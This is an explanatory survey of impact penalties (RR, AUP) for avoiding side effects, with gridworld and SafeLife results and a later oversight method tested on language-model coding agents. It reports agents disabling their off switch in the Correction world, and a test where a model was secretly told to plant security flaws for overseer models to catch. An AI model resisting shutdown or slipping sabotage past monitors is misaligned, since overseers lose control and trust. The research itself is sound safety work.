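In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or walk around it and push it to the right. The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which tests language-model agents in the same world, gives a total reward of 45 for pushing the box down and 43 for walking around it. Under the designer's hidden score, pushing the box down gets only 35. The penalty therefore has to outweigh a gain of only 2.

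Unreachability failed under every baseline. Neither push is reversible, because an agent that pushes the box to the right can push it back but then stands on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore get a penalty of 1, and the agent pushes the box into the corner to save two steps. The hundred vases example showed the same insensitivity to size. RR and AUP passed under every baseline, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to where the agent can still move it.

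| Measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | starting state | pass | pass | fail |
| Unreachability | inaction | pass | pass only if undiscounted | fail |
| Unreachability | stepwise inaction | pass | pass | fail |
| RR | starting state | fail | pass | pass |
| RR | inaction | pass | pass only if undiscounted and counting only losses | pass |
| RR | stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass |
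| AUP | starting state | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | inaction | pass | fail, or mixed if counting only losses | pass |
| AUP | stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass |

RR and AUP with the stepwise baseline passed all three worlds, and so did one form of RR with the inaction baseline. The team picked the best of eight weights for each penalty in each world, so a pass means only that at least one weight worked. The failures are firmer results, because a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights worked.

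### Five worlds and one weight

In 2019, Turner and colleagues ran a separate comparison in five worlds. Two of them appear above, *Options* as the box world and *Offset* as the vase world. In *Damage*, a person paces across the agent's path and disappears if the agent bumps into them. In *Interference*, a pallet moves toward a person, and the agent can block it. In *Correction*, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off switch.

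In *Penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, his post announcing the paper, Turner uses the sushi world to test for interference and calls the off-switch world "Survival", as Krakovna and colleagues do.

The agent earns 1 for the task and loses 2 from its hidden score if it causes the side effect. Doing the task carelessly thus scores −1, doing nothing scores 0, and doing the task safely scores 1. The default auxiliary set held 30 random goals, though five were enough. The agent learned over 6,000 episodes, acting at random in the first 4,000 and taking a random action a fifth of the time in the rest. Turner and colleagues used one default weight, λ = 0.67, for AUP in all five worlds, whereas Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight for each world.

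The gridworld tests used two versions of AUP. The model-free version learns everything from experience and compares acting now with doing nothing for one step. The planning version has a perfect model of the world and compares the results of those two choices at step 9. Further tests changed one design choice at a time in the planning version.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
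|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| RR | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

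#### Why RR failed two worlds

The RR agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, as in the first version of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues. In the table, AUP with the inaction baseline fails only Offset, and AUP that counts only losses fails only Correction. RR has both features and fails only those two worlds. Turner and colleagues conclude that AUP did better because of these differences in design, and they expect that RR would pass all five worlds with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses.

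Three years later, Turner's thesis drops the "expect" and states that RR would pass, but it reports no run of that version. Tests by Krakovna and colleagues support each half separately, since RR with the stepwise baseline passed the vase world and RR that counted changes in both directions left the off switch alone. They had no results for the stepwise baseline in the off-switch world, because their method for computing inaction rollouts assumes a deterministic environment and that world is not deterministic. The full combination therefore remains a well-supported prediction.

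### The off switch

In Correction, the agent shuts down before it can reach the goal unless it disables the off-switch. The best outcome is that it does nothing and leaves the task undone. Turner's post *Attainable Utility Preservation* reports that this level has about 19 states.

A penalty that counts only losses fails here, as it does with the robot that hides from being switched off, because disabling the switch only raises the auxiliary values. RR could in principle count a loss, since the agent can no longer reach the switched-off state. But a program that sets all auxiliary values to zero once the episode is over gives that state no value of its own.

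If the penalty also counts gains, it includes this rise. In the earlier example with a single goal that rewards staying on, the default discount factor of 0.996 gives a value of 250 if the agent disables the switch at once and 249 if it waits one step first. The model-free version divides this difference of 1 by a SCALE of 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is only 0.004λ. The planning version compares 250 with the 0 that follows an actual shutdown, so the penalty is about λ.

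The agent also receives a penalty of λ when it reaches the goal, because that ends the episode and sets every auxiliary value to zero. Ignoring discounting and small movement penalties, going to the goal gives a net return of about 1 − λ for the model-free agent and 1 − 2λ for the planning agent. At λ = 0.67, these are 0.33 and −0.34, so the model-free agent disables the switch and the planning agent does not. This agrees with the finding that the model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. By the same arithmetic, the planning agent would start disabling the switch once λ fell below about 0.5.

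#### Weights above 1

When λ is above 1, no AUP agent finishes its task, because ending the episode is penalized. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 − λ, which is negative, while a no-op always earns 0. This happens in every world and with any auxiliary goals, because SCALE measures the penalty relative to the agent's total ability.

This gives the designer an upper limit for the weight, but the limit depends on the task's value. If the task were worth 10 instead of 1, the limit would be 10. The penalty for finishing is also the same whether the vase is whole or broken, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

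#### What counting gains costs

A penalty on gains also applies to good changes. Suppose a robot repairs an elevator and can again reach the upper half of a building. An undiscounted RR that counts both gains and losses penalizes the repair about as much as wrecking the elevator. In tests on the vase world, undiscounted RR with the inaction baseline passed when it counted only losses, but failed when it also counted gains, because it then penalized rescuing the vase. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* considers this failure unimportant because the stepwise baseline removes it, but accepts the general drawback.

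In the tests by Turner and colleagues, an agent penalized for gains in attainable value as well as losses passed in all five worlds. But the worlds contain several dangers that penalizing gains helps avoid, and no task that requires the agent to restore a lost ability, which the penalty would hinder. The results therefore barely show this drawback.

#### Where the two studies disagree

The off-switch result also depends the most on the details. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty with the starting-state baseline, and suggested that this was because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that an AUP agent with the same baseline disabled it.

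The weight is probably the reason. The starting-state version of AUP did leave the switch alone when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues searched a range of weights up to 300 and chose the one with the best hidden score in each case. In this world, the best score comes from a weight so large that the agent never does the task.

With the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues got the same result as Turner and colleagues. Agents with the RR or AUP penalty disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when it counted changes in both directions. Agents with the unreachability penalty also left it alone. The difference between the two versions disappeared in another off-switch world, from the AI Safety Gridworlds suite, where an interruption freezes the agent in place and the episode continues. The benefit of counting gains may therefore depend on how a programmer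 represents being switched off.

### Preparing for future tasks without interfering

By 2020, interference was a habit that researchers could recognize in the sushi world but had not defined in general. The definition by Krakovna and colleagues, which an earlier section gave in words, leaves the agent only the auxiliary reward, the term that is meant to prevent side effects. The value of a policy π from the starting state is then

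$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^T r_{\text{aux}}(s_T)\right]$$

Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. The auxiliary reward creates an *interference incentive* if some policy π has

$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent without a task has no good reason to depart from the default, so any gain from departing, for instance by taking the dish off the belt, must come from the side-effect term.

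The basic future-task reward creates such an incentive in almost any world where things get used up, as the example of the meal showed. The version with a reference agent does not. This is Proposition 2 of the paper, which covers deterministic worlds. At step T, let $n_{i,T}$ be the number of steps the agent would need to reach goal i, and $n'_{i,T}$ the number the reference agent would need. If the task never ends, the auxiliary reward adds up to

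$$W_\pi(s_0) = \beta(1-\gamma) \sum_i F(i) \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,T + \max(n_{i,T},\ n'_{i,T})}$$

The larger of two numbers is at least as large as either one, and a higher power of γ is a smaller number. Replacing the maximum with $n'_{i,T}$ alone can therefore only raise the sum:

$$W_\pi(s_0) \ \leq\ \beta(1-\gamma) \sum_i F(i) \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,T + n'_{i,T}} = W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

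The right-hand side is what an agent gets by following the baseline policy, because it is then always in the same state as the reference agent.

In the sushi world, the reference agent stands still and the customer eats the dish. A goal that needs the dish is then infinitely far away for the reference agent, so it adds nothing to the reward, even if the agent has saved the dish. In the earlier five-state world, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, standing still at Home is worth 0.819 in total. Walking into the Hall immediately and staying there is worth 0.1 × 0.819 + 0.9 × 0.619, or about 0.64.

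If every state is a possible goal, any policy that ever takes the agent to a different state from the reference agent's does strictly worse than the baseline, because the reference agent has then reached a goal that the agent has not, namely its own current state. The proposition covers only the incentive created by the auxiliary reward, not what the agent will do for a task reward. It also does not extend to random worlds, where the paper's proposal requires comparing runs with the same random events.

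#### The worlds and the results

Krakovna and colleagues compared four agents: one without an auxiliary reward, one rewarded for being able to return to the start, and one for each of the two versions of the future-task reward. They changed the sushi world so that taking the dish required a longer route than leaving it alone. In the new vase world, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the agent can go around it. The box world stayed the same.

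The two hardest worlds are variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, with two or three coins to collect and as many boxes in the way. The agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes against walls, but it can't then move them away from the walls. A coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the task itself requires irreversible actions, just as making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

The figures are averages per episode over the last 1,000 episodes. They count dishes taken in the sushi world and side effects in the others.

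| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 coins | 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

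The agent rewarded for being able to return to its start did well only where it could finish the task without an irreversible action. In the coin worlds, it lost its whole auxiliary reward when it took the first coin, and afterwards it treated the boxes the same way as the agent with no auxiliary reward. This confirms the "what the hell effect" in a running agent. In the sushi world, it could not return to the start in any case, so it had no reward to protect and left the sushi alone.

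The exact future-task agent without a reference agent took the dish in every episode, even though this made its route longer. With a reference agent, it never took the dish, as Proposition 2 predicts. Both versions avoided every side effect in the vase, box and two-coin worlds. In the three-coin world, the exact method ran out of memory.

#### The learned version

The learned version replaces the table of reachabilities, which has a separate entry for each pair of states, with a small neural network. One part of the network turns the current state into five numbers, and another does the same for the goal state. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and squashes the sum to between 0 and 1 to estimate the value of the goal from the current state.

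In the three-coin world, the agent with the learned reward caused 1.04 ± 0.12 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for the agent without it, a reduction of about two thirds. The reduction was 73 percent with two coins, 78 percent in the box world and 88 percent in the vase world. The method worked less well as the worlds got harder, although the paper has too few worlds to establish a trend.

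Without a reference agent, the learned version took the dish 0.64 times per episode, compared with once per episode for the exact version. The difference is probably due to poor estimates rather than better incentives, since a perfectly estimated reward leads the agent to take the dish every time. With a reference agent, the learned version took it 0.05 times per episode. The learned agents needed only 90 percent of the full task reward, whereas the exact agents needed all of it.

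### Weights, no-ops and size

A designer outside the laboratory has to choose the weight without a hidden score. The 2020 study comes closer to that situation than the first one, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let the agent do its task. This choice requires only the ordinary task reward. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent behaves effectively. This works in Options, where the agent does not finish when λ is above 1, finishes safely when λ is somewhat below 1, and causes side effects only at much smaller values. In the announcement post, Turner counts the results as experimental support for setting the level of impact step by step.

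Both procedures would select the wrong weight in Correction, where the agent must disable the off switch to do the task. A designer who lowers the weight until the agent does the task would end up with an agent that disables the switch. The 2020 study's five worlds did not include Correction. The procedures are safe only if the task can be done safely, and a designer may not know whether it can.

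The agent also gains little from carelessness in these worlds. In the box world, pushing the box into the corner gains 2 points out of 50. In the version by Turner and colleagues, the two steps saved are worth only 0.8 percent of the reward, because discounting is the only reason to finish sooner. A small penalty outweighs gains of this size. The tests show clearly which way a penalty pushes the agent, because changing one design choice changes the result in one world. They provide much less evidence about a penalty competing with a large reward, which would outweigh a weighted penalty.

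In nearly every world, doing nothing (a no-op) is harmless. If the agent stands still, the box stays where it is and the customer eats lunch. No test resembles the car on the winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash. Correction comes closest, because doing nothing there leads to shutdown. In that world, the results changed with the length of the rollout, the weight and the way the program represented the end of an episode. Instead of using a simulator like the first study, the 2020 study estimated the result of a no-op from the agent's own experience. It assumed that the world stands still in states where the agent had not yet tried a no-op. In these worlds, that gave similar results to an exact model.

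Researchers still use the gridworlds, though often without the penalties. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses the box world to test rewards computed from a designer's temporal-logic specification of what should happen. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives language models a text version of the grids that lists the actions but doesn't describe the goal or the dangers. These experiments test how an agent behaves when it has to work out the safe course, and they provide no new evidence about RR or AUP.

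The most obvious limit of these tests is their size. A world with 19 states allows very few kinds of damage. Turner's walkthrough, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, notes that a small auxiliary set hurt performance most on Options, which has considerably more states than the other levels. If the penalty works by tracking access to individual states, the number of random goals it needs should grow with the number of states, and five would soon be too few.

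In a 2021 note, Turner describes another limitation, which a larger grid would not remove. In all of these worlds, the agent physically touches whatever it damages, so the damage affects what the agent itself can still do. Turner expects AUP to have more trouble with effects far from the agent, such as on the other side of the world, because they may not change the agent's auxiliary values.

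## Tests with learned value estimates in larger environments

Exact tables soon become impractical outside small gridworlds. Relative reachability (RR) requires a table of state pairs, and in a world with a billion states, a computer that filled in a billion entries per second would need about 32 years to go through it once. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs a far smaller table, but the agent would still have to try every action in a billion states to fill it.

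Researchers therefore replace the table with a neural network that takes a description of the state and returns estimated values. The network learns from the states the agent visits and estimates the values of similar ones. AUP needs one such network for each auxiliary goal. RR needs a network that takes both the current state and the state to reach, as in the learned future-task agent of Krakovna and colleagues. In both cases the penalty becomes a difference between two estimates.

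### What estimation errors do to the penalty

To prove that AUP's tables converge, Turner and colleagues bound how far errors can spread. If every auxiliary estimate is within e of its true value, each absolute difference is off by at most 2e, so PENALTY is off by at most 2e times the number of auxiliary goals. A reward error at every step adds up along the run, so it can shift the agent's own value estimates by up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size, which is 250 times with their default discount factor γ of 0.996. With a table, these errors fade, because e shrinks toward zero as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

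A neural network has no such guarantee. It uses the same weights for all states, so learning about one state changes the estimates for others, and the agent never visits most states. The error may therefore settle well above zero.

This error also favors doing nothing. Suppose a harmless step leaves the true auxiliary value unchanged, but the estimates for the step and the no-op each miss that value by a random amount. The absolute difference between the estimates is then almost always above zero. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, it averages 1.13σ. The no-op's penalty is always exactly zero, because the formula subtracts its estimate from itself. Noise therefore acts as an extra penalty on every other action, and a higher penalty weight increases it. In practice, the errors for two actions in the same state are probably similar and partly cancel,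 which makes the extra penalty smaller. Adding auxiliary goals does not remove it, because the formula takes absolute values before averaging.

Even with tables, the discount factor has to be a compromise. In the 2019 tests, the learning version of AUP did best on the box world with a discount factor of about 0.996. Lower discount factors made the penalty for ordinary movement large, and ones closer to 1 worsened the results because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. The later study in a larger world used 0.97, which reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 5 percent of its size.

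### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

That later study, a 2020 paper by Turner and colleagues, runs its tests in a game called SafeLife. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. The eight cells around the agent otherwise stay as they are, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The levels are randomly generated and have billions of possible states.

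The agent earns reward either for building gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Each level also contains green patterns that do not affect the reward, and a careless agent destroys them on its way.

Training took 5 million steps. The first 100,000 were random exploration to train the autoencoder, whose single-number output was the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a network learned the action values for this reward. The researchers then froze that network and trained the agent on its real task, with the AUP penalty, for the remaining 3.9 million steps. They left out SCALE, so the penalty's size depends on the arbitrary units of the autoencoder's output, and the penalty weights in this study are not comparable with the earlier ones. They also used no inaction rollouts, so when a touched pattern collapses many steps later, the penalty includes the damage only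 if the network has learned to predict its effect on the auxiliary value.

The AUP agent was trained with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Two comparison agents had no penalty, one trained with PPO and the other with DQN, an older algorithm. A third, also trained with PPO, lost reward for every cell that differed from the start of the level. The table compares the AUP agent with the PPO agent that had no penalty.

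| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO alone | Reward, relative to PPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells, easy levels | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build gray cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build gray cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The result on the last task is the most impressive, because the AUP agent also finished its episodes in two thirds of the time. The AUP agent did least well on the third task, where it earned less and its episodes lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO alone. Each AUP run took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for PPO alone.

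If an agent collects 111 percent of another's reward while paying a penalty, the other agent had not learned its task well, because the best possible policy for the task reward cannot earn less than any other policy. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty works partly as a shaping reward, which speeds up learning, since the AUP agent also learned faster than PPO once its task training began. They don't know why a reward made from a random exploration run would help with building gray cells. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), in which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced the game, found that simple impact penalties almost always lowered performance. In one difficult task, even mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it any safer.

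#### What the score measures

Turner and colleagues scored side effects using only the green cells. At the end of an episode, they compared the green cells with the arrangement that would have existed if the agent had never acted, and measured how far cells would have to move to turn one into the other. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

This score does not measure whether states stayed reachable. A crate that the agent permanently wedges into a corner adds nothing to it, and a pattern that the agent destroys counts in full even if it could be restored. The paper argues that an agent with a low score preserves the value of the correct goal, but this is true because the researchers defined that goal to include the green patterns. The results are evidence that the penalty protects something the task reward ignores, but only indirect evidence about the agent's abilities.

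The agent penalized for every changed cell did as well as AUP or better on side effects in the three tasks without random cells, though it always earned less reward. In those tasks almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so a penalty on changed cells is close to the side-effect score itself. When new cells appeared at random, this agent wandered around and usually earned no reward. AUP's higher reward in the static tasks fits its design, since it gives only a small penalty for moving a crate that can be moved back, while a penalty on changed cells is considerably larger.

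The researchers tested the agents on the same eight levels they had trained on, and chose the settings using only the easy building task, where AUP also reduced side effects the most. In a second experiment on that task, with the same default settings but new levels, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, rather than 27.8 percent. Turner and colleagues note that results varied with the randomly drawn levels, so I would treat 27.8 percent as the favorable end of a range.

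### Random projections, extra goals and an agent that stops moving

The autoencoder might matter more than the penalty, so the study also tried the random projection, which needs no training. It performed the same as PPO alone in the red-cell task and caused about as many side effects as DQN in the easy building task. In the task with random cells, it earned the same reward as full AUP and caused 48 percent fewer side effects than PPO. An almost arbitrary auxiliary goal can therefore work, though it worked well in only one of these tests.

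The results with more goals surprised the researchers. In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects without hurting the task. In SafeLife, AUP did well with one goal and poorly with four or eight, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its description of the method suggests that the test is weak evidence about the effect of varied goals. The researchers changed one setting at a time, so with four or eight goals the autoencoder presumably still produced a single number. If so, every goal was that same number, at most multiplied by a positive constant. Eight such goals would describe no more abilities than one, and they would add seven more networks, each with its own errors.

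In a separate test, the researchers varied the length of the autoencoder's code from 1 number to 64. Longer codes mostly led to more side effects, and the networks seemed to have more trouble learning the values of the goals based on them. In theory, a goal that captures more of the world might protect more of it, but in practice it protects little if the network can't learn it.

Side effects rose when the researchers trained on 16 or 32 levels, or on a new level in every episode, instead of eight. But in each case, even AUP's worst configuration caused fewer side effects than PPO alone. With a new level in every episode and a code of 16 numbers, AUP still showed signs of reducing side effects without losing reward. This is the study's best evidence that the method does not depend on memorizing eight levels.

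The penalty weight had a narrow useful range. Raising it from the default of 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights the agent stopped moving entirely. SCALE had made this limit predictable in the gridworlds, but without it a designer has to find the limit by trial. Noisy estimates add a penalty to every action, which would also discourage movement, although the study did not test whether this was the cause.

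Turner and colleagues also found that the order of learning mattered. They raised the penalty's weight gradually during training, from 0.001 to its final value, so that the agent first learned the task and then learned to do it with less damage. They explain that if the penalty grows too large too early, the agent avoids it by doing nothing. This reverses the 2019 advice to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. A designer can follow both by training a separate agent at each final weight, from high to low, and raising the weight slowly within each training run. But every run then begins with an agent that has almost no reason to be careful, so this method can't be used where damage during training is real.

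*RLVP* (2026) describes the same collapse with a different kind of penalty, one for bad steps on the way to a result. When none of an agent's attempts succeeds, the penalty may be the only signal to learn from, and the easiest way to reduce it is to stop acting. The paper's design rules are to penalize specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress, and to keep the reward for the outcome as the main signal. AUP follows the second rule but not the first, since it penalizes every change in estimated ability.

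### SafeLife and distance penalties after 2020

SafeLife gained a public benchmark in October 2020, two months before the SafeLife study appeared at a conference. Wainwright (2020) announced it for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*. Weights & Biases' *Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning* describes a fixed set of 100 puzzles used to score an agent's performance against its side effects. Fixed puzzles would have dealt with the weakness of testing agents on their training levels. The project seems to have gone quiet, since the later of the two posts listed on Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page is the benchmark announcement.

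In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid computing many auxiliary values. They penalize the agent according to a measure of distance between states and prove that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. A simple way to get this property is to penalize the change in distance from the starting state at each step. If the distance goes from 0 to 3 and back to 1, the penalties are 3 and −2, which add up to the final distance of 1. Damage that the agent repairs therefore adds nothing to the total. Their method needs no model of the world, and they describe it as scalable, but their experiments used gridworlds.

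### From auxiliary values to overseers

More recent work has mostly kept the form of AUP's penalty and changed its inputs. Nayebi's corrigible agent uses expected values instead of optimal ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) comes closest to current systems because its agents are language models. According to the paper, AUP requires someone to compute the optimal values of the auxiliary goals, provides no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, and doesn't guarantee how often the agent will do harm.

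Their method works when the agent is in use and does not retrain it. At each step the agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. The overseers that replace AUP's auxiliary goals score the same actions. One action, $a_0$, is a cautious default that takes the place of the no-op. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(s_t, a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|\,q_i(s_t, a) - q_i(s_t, a_0)\,\big|$$

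where $q_i$ is the score from overseer i. Afterwards, the system learns how bad the result was, as a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of harm the designer accepts, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, each harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each safe one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel the increase from one harmful action, so the weight can stay level only if one action in 20 does harm.

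Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight so high that the system always chooses the default. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations. If $\bar\lambda$ is 0.8, the starting weight is 0 and η is 0.1, the second term is 9/T. A designer who asks for 5 percent gets a guarantee of 14 percent after 100 steps and 5.09 percent after 10,000.

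The proof assumes that the default action never does harm, that the system learns the true loss of each action, and that every other action has a penalty above zero. The last assumption fails if a harmful action gets the same scores as the default. No weight can then stop that action, and each time it does harm the weight rises, which only blocks other actions that might be harmless. The paper extends the guarantee to noisy and delayed reports of the loss.

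An overseer's score describes a proposed action, whereas AUP was meant to measure what the agent could still achieve after it. The penalty therefore covers an ability only if some overseer estimates that ability. The method also keeps AUP's absolute value, which was originally intended to stop an agent from resisting shutdown, but here it penalizes actions that the overseers rate above the default.

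#### A coding agent with planted flaws

The main test used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the usefulness score rose with the effort. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly instructed it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The other two patches were always honest, and the lowest-effort one was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model (Claude Haiku 4.5) scored every patch, each with only four random files from the project for context.

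The share of flawed patches that the system chose stayed close to the target. The last column of the table, which I calculated myself, shows a simpler rule for comparison. That rule ignores the overseers and picks at random between the most thorough patch and the default, with the odds set to let through the same share of flaws.

| Target | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
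|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

Always choosing the default solved 12 percent of the issues, so with a target flaw rate of 5 percent, oversight kept only about a seventh of the gain offered by the thorough patches. It solved at most 1.2 percentage points more issues than random choice, or about four out of 300. Most of the control over the flaw rate comes from the feedback rule, which receives information after every choice about whether the patch was flawed. The overseers contribute less in this test than the closeness of the flaw rate to the target suggests.

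The feedback rule kept the rate close to its target when the setup changed. With models from the GPT-5.4 family and a target of 10 percent, the rate was 12.2 percent with one overseer and 9.7 percent with ten. Four ways of choosing the default action all gave rates within 1.1 percentage points of the target. Partway through another test, the share of planted flaws rose from 20 to 80 percent. With a target of 5 percent, the rate during that stretch was 6.1 percent, while a majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2 percent.

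#### Text games and a direct comparison with AUP

The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. The games have no do-nothing action, so the researchers took the action with the fewest violations as the default. In one game, the agent without oversight committed violations on 21.5 percent of its steps and scored 54.0. With a target of 15 percent, it committed them on 12.7 percent and scored 55.5. In a second game, a target of 10 percent cut violations from 30 to 8.2 percent, and the agent kept 76 percent of its reward. In both games, the same model that found the violations also picked the default, so the system had reliable information about harm before it acted, which a real agent would rarely have.

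The paper also compares the method with AUP at a fixed weight, in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The auxiliary goals were to avoid harming each of eight species, and a program computed their optimal values exactly. The adjustable weight earned 70 and the fixed weight earned 62, at nearly the same rate of harmful steps (22.9 percent against 22.5). The adjustable weight's rate also varied much less between runs. On two sample routes of 70 steps, the adjustable agent harmed fewer animals in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19), for a total of 116 against 107. Overman and Bayati consider the winter result the right tradeoff, because the agent explored almost twice as many squares. The loss in this test records only whether a step harmed any animal, so the rule treats a step that harms one animal the same as a step that harms ten.

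The comparison doesn't test auxiliary goals that are defined without reference to the harm, which is the case AUP's random goals were meant for. It also doesn't use learned values, so SafeLife remains the main test of AUP's original formula when value estimates contain errors.

### Deployed systems

There seems to be no public evidence from a deployed system that uses RR or AUP. All the tests above took place in games, benchmarks or simulations, where the researchers could check the true outcome of every run. Overman and Bayati say that their planted flaws cannot replace measurements in ordinary use, which would require someone to find out afterwards which actions did harm. They also say that their method controls a long-run average and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A system can meet a 5 percent target even if one action in twenty does enormous damage, as long as the loss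 function scores each of those actions no higher than 1. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues warn developers not to rely blindly on a side-effect penalty, even a well-tested one.
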